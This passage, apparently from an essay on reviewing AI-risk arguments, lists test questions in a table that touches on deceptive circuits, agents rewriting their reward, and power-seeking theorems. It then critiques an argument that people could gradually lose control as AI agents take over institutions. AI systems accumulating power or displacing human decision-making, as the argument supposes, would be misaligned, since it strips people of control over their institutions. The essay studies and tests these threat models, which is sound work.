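| Can an experimenter apply the definition? | People agree about what a system does but not about whether it qualifies | Researchers disagree about what counts as search in a network |
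| Is the result possible or common? | One example supports a claim about most systems | The argument about minimal circuits needs only one task with a deceptive solution |
| Does the conclusion survive a change in design? | It disappears although the agent is just as capable | An agent that scores plans by its present reward function has no reason to rewrite it |
| Do trained systems meet the hypotheses? | Nobody can say what measurement would settle it | The power-seeking theorems weight reward functions equally, but training may not |

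### Trying the questions on gradual disempowerment

Levine summarizes an argument that people could gradually lose control to AI. Competition pushes people to delegate work to systems they don't understand, because those who refuse fall behind. Companies, states and armies roughly serve human interests for now because they consist of humans. Once they consist mostly of AI agents, these institutions' goals may drift away from what people value.

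The argument cites no theorem, so a reviewer can start by asking which outcomes it rules out. "May drift" rules out none. A more testable claim is that institutions will serve people noticeably worse after AI agents take over most of their decisions. Testing this requires a measure of how well an institution serves people that doesn't depend on who runs it. If "serving people" meant having human staff in charge, the conclusion would be true by definition.

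The meaning of "most of their decisions" also depends on which decisions we count. An insurer might let AI settle 95% of its claims while people still write the rules for settling all of them. AI would then make nearly all the decisions, but people would still choose the company's goals. It would be better to count only policy decisions that no person reviews.

The step about competition is easy to formalize. Suppose companies that delegate start with 10% of a market, and their sales grow 2% a year relative to everyone else's. They reach half the market after about 111 years, or after about 23 if the advantage is 10% a year. So companies that delegate eventually dominate the market if their advantage lasts, but people may have a century to respond or only a couple of decades. Levine's example of a trading bot that outperforms a human trader, although its creators can't say why, shows that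 such an advantage is possible. It may not be common outside highly competitive fields like trading, since courts, for instance, rarely lose business to faster courts.

Now suppose the AI systems stay equally capable but the institution is different. A vending-machine company with no staff still has to stock what customers will buy, so replacing its employees may change little. An army has no customers, and soldiers' willingness to disobey an order to fire on a crowd may be an important safeguard. The hidden assumption is that institutions serve people mainly because of who works in them, not because of pressure from customers, voters and courts. That pressure could also weaken, for example if people who lose their jobs have less money to spend. Researchers could compare offices of the same public agency that automated at different times to see whether the service got worse, but without such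 evidence the verdict is "relocated".
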